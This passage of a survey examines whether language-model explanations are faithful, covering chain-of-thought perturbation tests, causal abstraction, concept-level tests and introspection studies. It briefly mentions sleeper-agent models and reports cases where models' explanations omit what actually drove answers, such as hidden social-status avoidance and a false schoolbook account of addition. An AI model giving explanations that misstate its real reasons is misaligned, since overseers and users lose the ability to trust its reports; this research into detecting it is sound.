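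The disagreement matters most when the test inputs do not trigger the behaviour somebody fears. Parcalabescu and Frank mention "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular signal appears. An explanation could correctly predict thousands of such a model's ordinary decisions and reveal nothing about the signal. Consistent answers about income may well be enough for the loan applicant, but a safety inspector would also need evidence from inside the model.

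### Whether the tests agree

If the tests all measured one underlying quality, they should at least favour the same explanations. Earlier researchers had used different models and datasets, which made comparison difficult, so Parcalabescu and Frank ran the main tests on the same ones. The table gives the share of e-SNLI examples that passed each test:

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, chat version | Falcon 7B | GPT-2 |
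|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 65% | 52% | 12% | 58% |
| Misleading hint | 1% | 38% | 1% | 100% |
| Early answering | 53% | 27% | 1% | 0% |
| Adding mistakes | 58% | 18% | 5% | 0% |
| Filler tokens | 57% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing | 47% | 71% | 99% | 100% |

The tests differ in how they rank the models, not only in their pass rates. Different pass rates alone wouldn't show a conflict, since one test may just be harder than another. The original Llama 2 does better than its chat version on four tests and worse on two. On the tests that involve a chain of thought, GPT-2's answers hardly change whatever the researchers do, so it gets a perfect score where the answer should stay the same and zero where it should change.

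These models are old, and some were no better at e-SNLI than guessing. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about current models, but it shows that a single score can be misleading. Parcalabescu and Frank also checked whether individual explanations that passed the other tests had higher CC-SHAP scores. Most of the correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2, which is roughly the margin of error with 100 examples. The inserted-word test agreed with CC-SHAP most often.

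Sun and colleagues instead compared the tests by training models to do better on one and measuring how their scores on the others changed. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about science and one about logic. For each question, a model wrote several chains of thought, which the researchers scored with one of the tests. They then trained the model to write more like the highest-scoring chain, in some runs by contrasting it with the lowest-scoring one. They measured how much the probability of the original answer fell, rather than counting changed answers.

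Training on one of the four damage tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases for the science questions and 51 of 72 for the logic questions. If the tests had nothing in common, scores might still improve in about half of the cases by chance. The tests therefore seem to share something, but a gain on one does not reliably bring a gain on another. On the science questions, gains carried over in 75% of cases for Llama 3.1 but 54% for Gemma 3.

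The clearest conflict was between adding mistakes and paraphrasing. When Sun and colleagues trained models to react to mistakes in their chains of thought, the paraphrasing score got worse in 8 of 12 cases. They suggest that training a model to be sensitive to changes in the text may also make it sensitive to harmless changes in wording.

The damage tests agreed better with the test that makes the model forget a step. Training on the forgetting test improved scores on the damage tests and CC-SHAP, counted together, in 24 of 30 cases for science and 23 of 25 for logic. Training on a damage test improved the forgetting score in 40 of 48 cases. But the gains were often small. Even the best damage test raised the forgetting score for science questions by only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

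The study is also a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026). In it, Sun concludes that no single measure is enough for all tasks and uses. Using several measures makes it harder to succeed by meeting one narrow requirement, but it can't show that any of them is valid. Sun and colleagues say they tested whether the measures agree, not whether they are valid. They mention a direct test of validity that researchers attempted by editing models to create pairs of chains of thought, one faithful and one not, and checking which one each measure rated as more faithful.

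An example from the training shows why an explanation that agrees with a prediction may not report what produced it. Qwen 2.5 had to choose a good way to improve one's health, given the fact that rest is good for health. Before training, it chose "a spa trip" but wrote that a spa trip might not improve general health. After training, it made the same choice and wrote that a spa trip implies rest, which fits the given fact. The new explanation supports the answer much better and may also be closer to how the model chose, but the earlier one could have accurately reported that the model had little basis for its choice.

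## Whether an explanation can be both abstract and faithful

Madsen and colleagues write that more abstract explanations may reflect the model less, a trade-off they call "necessary" because the purpose of interpretability is to communicate the model to people. If they are right, an explanation such as "the praise outweighs the complaint", however carefully produced, will be less faithful than a good list of word scores.

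### The argument for a trade-off

The survey gives the argument in two sentences and relies on Miller's finding that people select one or two causes out of a great many. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. People can understand an explanation only if it gives a few selected causes.
2. Selecting a few causes means leaving others out.
3. An explanation that leaves causes out does not fully reflect the model.
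4. More abstract explanations leave out more.
5. More abstract explanations are therefore less faithful.

The claim that people need explanations that select among causes has good support. Calderon and Reichart include this selection in their definition of an explanation. Following Miller, they distinguish finding causes from explaining, which also involves choosing among the causes and presenting them to a particular audience. On this view, a set of SHAP values alone is not an explanation, but a chart of them with guidance on how to read it is.

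But people need word-score explanations to be selective just as much, which is why LIME scores only some of the words. This selection makes concrete explanations incomplete too.

How much a short explanation leaves out also depends on the model. In the bottleneck model with two concepts, an explanation that gives both values and both weights includes everything the final step uses. It leaves out only how the neural network computed the two values.

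An incomplete explanation can still be true. "The praise for the film's looks raised the probability of *positive*" is true even if the word "drama" raised it as well. "The label is positive only because of the praise" would then be false. In practice, the line between incomplete and false is less clear, because readers draw conclusions from what an explanation omits. If a bank says it rejected a loan because of unstable income, the applicant will assume that their postal code had little to do with it. If the postal code mattered more, the applicant ends up with a false belief, even though the stated reason was true. An explanation can therefore omit causes that had little effect without misleading readers, but not causes that had a large effect.

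The weakest step is the claim that more abstract explanations leave out more. "Both words are needed" is more abstract than a score of 0.5 for "funny" and 0.5 for "moving", but it contains information about the classifier that the two scores don't. The experiments also don't show simulatability declining steadily as explanations become more abstract. Chen and colleagues found almost no relationship between an explanation's generality and its precision, and in Hong and Roth's comparison of explanation types, chains of thought helped more than quoted words or sentences.

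*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) states that a simplified model of a system is faithful only if it preserves the system's causal relationships. Some abstract descriptions may meet this condition and others may not, so researchers need a way to test them.

### Testing a concept inside the network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple, high-level account is true of a complicated system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies it to neural networks. Each variable in the account, such as "the review contains praise", corresponds to some internal state of the network. The account is faithful if changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding state.

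Suppose that someone explains the film review classifier with a small algorithm. It computes *V*, which is 1 if the criticism after "but" outweighs the praise, and 0 otherwise. It also computes *R*, which is 1 if the reviewer recommends the film anyway, and 0 otherwise. The label is "negative" if *V* = 1 and *R* = 0, and "positive" otherwise. The review of the suspense drama contains no recommendation, so *R* = 0, but the classifier labels it "positive". *V* must therefore be 0, which means that "unfulfilling" does not outweigh "handsome" for the classifier.

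Researchers can use an interchange intervention to test whether the network computes *V*. They choose some of the network's internal numbers that might represent *V*, run the network on one review, the source, and record those numbers. Then they run it on another review, the base, replacing the same numbers with the recorded ones during the run. They also make the swap in the algorithm, taking *V* from the source and everything else from the base. If the chosen numbers represent *V*, the network and the algorithm should produce the same label.

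The table shows four such swaps, with invented results. The crime story reads "pretty but unbearable crime story", with *V* = 1 and *R* = 0. The recommended drama is the original review with "see it anyway" added, so *V* = 0 and *R* = 1.

| Base | Source | Algorithm's label | Network's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspense drama | Crime story | negative | negative |
| Crime story | Suspense drama | positive | positive |
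| Crime story | Recommended drama | positive | positive |
| Recommended drama | Crime story | positive | negative |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the labels match:

accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[network's label after the swap = algorithm's label after the swap]

Here it is 3/4, or 75%. The mismatch came from putting *V* = 1 into the recommended drama. The recommendation should have kept the label positive, but the network's label became negative, so the chosen numbers probably represent its overall verdict on the crime story instead of *V* alone. Testing an algorithm without *R* could not have revealed this, because *V* alone would determine the label, so swapping *V* would be the same as swapping the verdict.

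A network may spread *V* over many numbers that also represent other things. Researchers therefore often train a mapping from the network's internal numbers to a new list in which *V* has its own place. They swap that part of the list and convert the result back. The mapping is usually a rotation, which is like turning the axes of a graph without moving the points.

Geiger and colleagues report a success with this approach. The network received two pairs of objects and had to answer "yes" if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not match its steps to separate groups of neurons, but they could match them to separate parts of the network's activation space after rotating it.

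A small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand illustrates why an explanation can be abstract without being false. Two of its units compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the first pair of inputs. If the inputs are 5 and 3, the units hold 2 and 0, and if the inputs are equal, both units hold 0. The variable "the first pair matches" ignores how far apart the inputs are. If the rest of the network responds only to whether both units are 0, the variable omits nothing that affects the output.

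### Mappings that fit too easily

High accuracy is convincing only if a wrong algorithm would have scored lower, and Geiger and colleagues give an example in which it might not have. A circuit checks whether the first pair of inputs matches, then computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step. The final answer is "yes" exactly when both pairs match or neither does, so the result for the second pair follows from the final answer and the result for the first. A mapping can use this to "find" a separate check of the second pair, even though the circuit has no such step.

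Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. Under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. The assumptions are that each layer preserves enough information to identify the input, that changing that layer can produce every output, and that the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps. There must also be no more possible inputs than whole numbers, which holds for written text.

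The result is less surprising given that an unlimited mapping can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. It can identify the input from the internal state, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and produce a state that makes the network output that answer.

Sutter and colleagues tested this with Pythia, a family of publicly available language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm determines the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible mapping, accuracy reached 100% even for untrained models with random weights, which could not do the task. With rotations, accuracy was close to perfect only for the fully trained model.

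However, the flexible mappings had low accuracy when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared during the mapping's training. Sutter and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers should check whether a mapping works beyond its training data.

In their reply, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the mapping between the two is strange, since the mapping does let researchers control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. But they don't think every such algorithm explains the network well. People usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs, and a mapping that has little to do with how the system works is unlikely to help.

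Another response is to allow only simple mappings, but these can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines cases that require two "directions" in a network, each a weighted combination of its internal numbers. One direction distinguishes inputs that have some property from inputs that don't, and the other changes the output. Even if the network never uses the first to control the second, a mapping can connect them, so that swapping the property changes the output as if the network had relied on that property.

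They demonstrated this with a rule that no competent language model should follow: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs. In "The man next to the counter", replacing the supposed gender variable with its value from a sentence about a woman could push the model towards "are" instead of "is". The mapping was a rotation followed by a simple adjustment of two numbers. In another experiment, they controlled a text's sentiment using its topic (food or entertainment) instead of its positive or negative adjectives. An interchange intervention could therefore seem to support the explanation "the review is negative because it is about food" even if the model had relied on the adjectives.

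Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that such a match does not by itself show where in the network a variable is represented. Causal abstraction, like tests that change the input, is therefore more useful for rejecting explanations than for confirming them. It still gives the claim "the criticism outweighed the praise" a precise meaning inside a network, and shows that the claim is not false merely because it is abstract.

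### Testing concepts from the outside

Researchers can't change the internal states of many commercial models. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests whole concepts by changing only the input. Its tasks are multiple-choice questions, so the results concern classification.

In one example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. The model chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. Its explanations cited traits or skills 85% of the time, age 62% of the time and gender never. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model still chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time, and again never mentioned gender.

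The method generalises this comparison. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The researchers collect 50 answers to each version and measure how far the distribution of answers moves. If *P*(*y*) is the original probability of answer *y* and *P*′(*y*) its probability after the change, the effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

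effect = Σ *P*′(*y*) · log(*P*′(*y*) / *P*(*y*))

averaged over the different changes to the concept. In the nursing example, the probability of choosing the 54-year-old rises from 0.26 to 0.70, so the effect of gender is

0.70 · log(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 · log(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42

with natural logarithms. An effect of 0 would mean that the answers had not changed.

Matton and colleagues also measure how often the model's explanations cite each concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and these citation rates. It is high if the explanations mostly cite concepts that matter. Because a question may contain only a few concepts, they use a statistical model that combines information from all questions in a dataset.

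They applied the method to 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table gives the scores with 90% credible intervals:

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

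The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the three models is uncertain, and all three models are more than two years old. The results for individual concepts are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man have signed up to help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model must choose which man is generally incompetent or answer "undetermined".

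| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

Both models nearly always answered "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both often chose the man who had asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training made the models avoid judging people when a question mentions their social status, and that the explanations hid this. They also found hidden social bias. GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to call the man who asked for help incompetent when he was the rich one.

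The medical questions had a similar problem. One describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and now refuses food and fluids. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer (0.32), but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

Abstraction does not explain these failures. "The patient's mental status" is about as abstract as "the patient's vital signs", and the explanations cited the wrong one. GPT-4o could have written that it chose "undetermined" partly because the question compared a rich man with a poor one, which would have been more faithful than its actual explanation and just as abstract and easy to read.

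The method has weaknesses of its own. The second language model sometimes makes mistakes when it rewrites a question. The score also ignores the direction of an effect, so an explanation that cited the men's wealth but claimed it had favoured the wrong man would score the same as an accurate one. Finally, the method measures only how much a concept affects the answer, not how the model uses that concept.

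### Right about behaviour, wrong about the mechanism

An explanation can correctly predict what a model does and still misdescribe how the model does it. Addition is an example, although it is a wider task than classification because the answer can be any number. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku solved problems such as 36 + 59. One parallel path estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

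The schoolbook explanation is faithful to the model's behaviour, at least when the model adds correctly. A reader who believes it will predict the right answer to any sum, as will a reader who knows about the parallel paths, so correct answers can't distinguish the two explanations. The model's mistakes might distinguish them. Forgetting to carry makes the answer ten too low, and only when the last digits add up to ten or more, whereas a slightly wrong estimate could also make it ten too high.

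The model's explanation is false as an account of the mechanism, because the path that finds the last digit does not pass a carried 1 to a step that adds the tens. A true explanation could be just as short and abstract, for example "I estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately." More detail about carrying would not have made the model's explanation truer, because it describes a different method.

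A network can also use a sensible method of addition other than the one taught in school. Goodfire describes an addition module that breaks a sum into smaller problems and solves them in parallel. For 6 + 8, it finds the remainders when the sum is divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4, and combines results like these into an answer.

Even looking inside the network can produce false support for the schoolbook explanation. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues searched for a "carry the 1" variable in Llama 3.1 8B, a different language model, which gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. They did not find one using rotations, but they did using the slightly more flexible mapping. 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so replacing the variable's value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81. Swaps like this often changed the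 answer as predicted.

The researchers then removed the part of the internal state that supposedly represented the carry. Accuracy should have fallen sharply if the model needed this part, but it fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed random parts of the same size, accuracy averaged 99.1%. They note that language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the result is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model did not use the variable.

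The purpose of an explanation determines whether the difference between behaviour and mechanism matters. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) points out that a bare list of a network's inputs and outputs already counts as a causal abstraction of it. At that level, the schoolbook explanation and the parallel one are equally good, because they differ only in their intermediate steps. Someone who wants to know whether to trust a sum may not care about those steps, but someone who wants to repair the model or predict unusual mistakes does. A sentence such as "I carried the 1" describes a step, so it is a stronger claim than saying that the answer will be 95.

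### Two concepts that occur together

Suppose that reviews with a lot of praise nearly always have an enthusiastic tone. "The label is positive because of the praise" and "the label is positive because of the tone" will then predict the classifier's labels about equally well. To choose between them, researchers have to change one concept without the other:

| Change to the review | Classifier uses only praise | Classifier uses only tone | Either is enough |
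|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the praise | label changes | no change | no change |
| Remove the enthusiastic tone | no change | label changes | no change |
| Remove both | label changes | label changes | label changes |

When either concept alone is enough for the prediction, changing one at a time makes both seem irrelevant, so an explanation that correctly cited praise and tone would look unfaithful. Matton and colleagues assume that each concept can change without affecting the others, and acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. They suggest changing several concepts at once, as in the last row of the table.

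Sometimes nobody can separate the concepts in a realistic text. It is hard to remove all enthusiasm from "I adored every minute" and leave the praise intact. Tests with ordinary reviews then cannot show whether the classifier responds to enthusiasm or to praise, and an explanation that names only one claims more than the evidence supports. "The label is positive because the reviewer expresses approval" covers both possibilities. It is more abstract than either explanation and less likely to be false, contrary to the trade-off argument.

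### Explanations too vague to be false

That strategy can produce explanations that are true but uninformative. "The model considered the overall content of the review" will hardly ever be false, whatever the classifier did, but it fits a positive label as well as a negative one, and readers cannot learn from it which changes to the review would affect the prediction.

Such a sentence implies no answer to any counterfactual question, so Chen and colleagues' precision, which divides by the number of questions with an implied answer, is undefined. In Mayne and colleagues' test, predictions should be about as accurate with the sentence as without an explanation, so the gain should be about zero. If a reader takes the sentence to cite every concept equally often, Matton and colleagues' correlation is also undefined, because the citation rates do not vary. None of these usual measures would count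 the sentence as faithful, although their results do not show that it is false.

Vagueness is different from abstraction. "The reviewer expresses approval" is abstract, but it would be false if the classifier still labeled the review positive after someone removed all signs of approval. A word-based explanation can also be vague. For example, "Some of the words in the review affected the label" refers only to pieces of the input but is almost impossible to refute. A useful test of faithfulness therefore has to check what an explanation rules out, as well as whether anything contradicts it.

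### What remains of the trade-off

A more abstract explanation must contain less information in one case, when someone produces it by removing detail from a more specific one. The bottleneck model gave the suspense drama a value of 0.9 for praise and 0.8 for disappointment, with weights of +2.4 and −0.8. A reader can calculate from these numbers that the label would become negative if the value for praise fell below 0.64 / 2.4, or about 0.27. The summary "the praise outweighs the disappointment" is true and easier to remember, but a reader cannot calculate that threshold from it.

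A simpler explanation may also be less accurate. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that follows a simple algorithm except for one pair of inputs, which it wrongly treats as the same. An algorithm that included this exception would match the network perfectly, but the simple one may explain more, for instance by letting readers recognise the exception as a mistake. A written explanation can mention that there are exceptions, though a reader who needs to know about a particular input will still want them listed.

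A short explanation of a complicated model has to leave things out, and a general rule may have to allow exceptions. This applies to word scores as well as sentences, and what remains can still be true. People need explanations that select only some of the causes, but it does not follow that an explanation becomes less faithful as it becomes more abstract. The both-or-either example contradicts that claim.

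An abstract explanation can be as faithful as a concrete one, but it is harder to test and usually takes more evidence to establish. Changing only the praise in a review, for example, is harder than deleting the word "handsome". If the explanation makes a claim about the classifier's mechanism, researchers must also find the part of the network that represents praise, and a flexible mapping between the concept and the network can make a false claim appear true.

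## Whether a model has special knowledge of its own reasons

A self-explanation comes from the network that made the prediction, so it could contain information that no outsider has, but it could also be the reason any well-informed outsider would have suggested. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people's reports of their own reasons often matched what observers would guess. A report that matches may still be true, but it isn't evidence that the person knew anything the observer didn't.

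*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people accurately reported how heavily they weighed the features of different options, and others in which they were less accurate. The highest correlation between reported and actual weights in these studies was about 0.80.

The comparison with people is limited. Researchers can show an outside model thousands of the tested model's answers, and they can question the tested model again in a new conversation, where it has no memory of the first. The outsiders in these experiments are mostly other language models, which have learned from much the same text as the tested model and may guess its reasons better than a stranger could guess a person's. "Special knowledge" here means only information about a model that an outsider could not work out from its inputs and outputs, and having it doesn't imply that the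 model is conscious of anything.

### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict facts about their own answers. In one example, the model had to predict the second character it would write if it continued "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". In other tasks, the model had to predict whether it would pick one of two particular options in a multiple-choice test, so only some of the tasks are classification. The models had to reply without a chain of thought.

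A second model then learned to predict the first model's answers from the same number and mix of examples. If the examples contained everything useful, the second model should have done about as well as the first, or better if it was more capable. The table shows how often the predictions were right on new kinds of question:

| Model to predict | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
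|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

The difference remained with more examples. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without asking it any questions about itself. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%.

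*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the two models in such experiments may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, and that these differences could produce the advantage without any introspection. Binder and colleagues tested pairs of models in both directions, which rules out the possibility that one model is simply better at predicting. But each model could still find its own kind of answer easiest to predict. For example, a model that would write "Fuji" might also name "Fuji" if asked what an average writer would put.

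Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. The model would first work out internally what it would answer, then read off the second character of that answer. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. For example, they could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, perhaps because they could not compose a whole review before replying.

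Through self-simulation, a model can learn its answer but not necessarily its reasons. A classifier that silently ran itself on the suspense drama review would find out that the label was "positive", but not whether "handsome" or "drama" was responsible. To find that out, it could simulate the review again, leaving out one word at a time. In the closest experiment to this, models predicted whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama predicted its own reactions with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%, so Llama had no advantage.

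### Exchanging explanations between models

Mayne and colleagues looked for special knowledge in the explanations themselves. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. Predictors from other families then used it to predict the first model's answers to counterfactual inputs. The table gives the normalised simulatability gain, averaged over three models from each family:

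| Model family | With its own explanations | With another model's explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The small mismatches are due to rounding.) All five differences favour the model's own explanations, and none is likely to be due to chance. But explanations from other models still produced 88% to 95% of the gain.

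The advantage is even smaller when measured as accuracy. Predictors were already right roughly 70% to 74% of the time without explanations, so an extra 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain corresponds to only about 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of accuracy.

Part of the advantage may come from the private reasoning that most of these models write before they answer. A model can consult this text when it explains itself, but the outsider never sees it and might do just as well with a copy. The Gemma 3 models do not produce such reasoning, and their advantage was the smallest of the five but still clearly above zero. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of introspection.

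The Gemma result can also be explained without assuming that a model has information about how it made a particular prediction. The model that wrote a replacement explanation was explaining its own answer, not the other model's. Suppose one model generally bases its predictions of heart disease on age, and another on chest pain. Each may mention its usual feature whenever it explains a prediction, even if it has no information about how it made that one. Its explanations would still help predict its next answer better than the other model's would.

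The outsiders also had very little evidence because they had not studied the other model's answers, whereas Binder and colleagues gave their outsiders thousands of examples. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that cannot be derived from a model's inputs and outputs, but their experiment doesn't establish this. To do so, it would need an outsider that had seen many of the model's answers and was trying to explain them.

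### Training models to report their reasons

Plunkett and colleagues gave models arbitrary preferences that nobody could guess, and then asked about them. They invented 100 decision-makers who each faced one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. The options always differed in five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The decision-maker took the option with the higher score,

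score = Σ *wᵢ* · *aᵢ*

where *wᵢ* is the weight of attribute *i* and *aᵢ* its value on a common scale. Suppose that Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40, and that the other attributes are equal. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 72 − 32 = 40, and one with values of 0.5 and 0.2 scores 40 − 8 = 32, so he takes the first.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned from 50 choices by each decision-maker without seeing the weights behind them. Plunkett and colleagues used the models' new choices to estimate the weights the models were using, and asked the models to report those weights in separate conversations. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without this training, it was 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense cannot explain the trained models' reports.

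The researchers next trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also improved for new characters about whom the models had learned no special preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. This last result is weaker evidence of special knowledge, because the models were using their own ideas of, for instance, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer, and an outsider might share those ideas. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale.

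An outsider who watched enough choices could estimate even the random weights, as the researchers did. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose like Macbeth may simply have made the models tend to describe his preferences correctly.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer questions whose answers other methods had already found. One task was to describe the inputs that activate a direction in a network's internal numbers. If "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" activate it, a good description is "city names". Another was to predict what happens when researchers replace part of the internal state for "Paris is the capital of" with the matching part for "Rome is the capital of". The third was a classification task in which a multiple-choice question included a remark such as "Hint: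 B", and the explaining model had to predict whether and how the answer would change without the hint.

The table shows how often the explaining model got both parts of its prediction exactly right when the tested model was Qwen 3 8B:

| Explaining model | Replaced internal state | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

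Qwen's 25-point advantage on the hints could come from special knowledge of a reason or from self-simulation. If Qwen chooses B when given "Hint: B", removing the hint changes its answer only if it would choose something else, such as C, without the hint. A model that can work out its answers with and without the hint can therefore solve the task without any record of how the hint affected it.

Results on describing internal directions suggest that another model can describe a model's directions as well as the model itself can, if the two are similar enough. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 when it described its own directions. On the same directions, the earlier Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, a version trained for conversation scored 77.1, and Qwen 3 8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9 at first, but much of its disadvantage came from the mismatch between the two models'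 internal numbers, since it scored 74.1 after Li and colleagues trained a conversion between them.

Training with hints may also teach something very narrow. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to mention a planted cue in their chain of thought only if it had affected their answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that the method gained 35 percentage points in tests with planted cues but only 2 on more general benchmark questions. The models may have learned mainly to watch for suspicious remarks in a prompt.

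### Finding causes that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, wanted to test explanations of behaviour whose causes nobody had planted. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A model writes 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, picks out unexpected behaviour, and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it.
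3. The same Claude model edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways. After each edit, the tested model writes 30 new responses, and another model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge model checks how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code that contained the function randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and then adds 2, so the range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b".

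Renaming just one parameter also removed most of the errors. The error rate fell from about 87% to 17% when only "max" changed, and to 7% when only "min" did. The mistake therefore depended mostly on having both names, much like the classifier that needs both "funny" and "moving". With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was still 57%. The best explanation is that names that suggest the two ends of a range misled Gemma. The experiments support this abstract cause better than they support blaming either word alone.

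The researchers turn each investigation into up to four claims that a specific edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moves by at most 15. They use only these measured results as correct answers, because the written account of the cause may be incomplete or partly wrong. For the main tests, they also remove claims with a vague cause, a result that did not recur, or an edit that changes several things at once.

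The tested model gives open-ended responses, so these results concern a broader task than classification. Judging a claim, however, means choosing between two labels.

### Tools that put activations into words

Activations are the internal numbers that a network computes as it processes a text. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three tools for describing them helped a language model judge the claims:

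- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The predictor chooses a passage of the conversation and asks about the activations there.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* is trained to write a free description of an activation. The predictor chooses up to 32 tokens at a time and receives a description for each.
- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation down into a small number of features, each with a short label that a program has written. The predictor again chooses up to 32 tokens and sees the 15 most active features for each.

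The predictor always saw the conversation and could use its tool up to five times per claim. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 27B with three predictors. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1.

| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
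|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini much worse. The result was the same for Qwen 3 8B. Allowing more tool uses, showing more tokens, or having Claude Fable 5 improve the prompts overnight made no difference. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, and three had worked on the natural-language autoencoder, so they had strong reason to make these tools work well.

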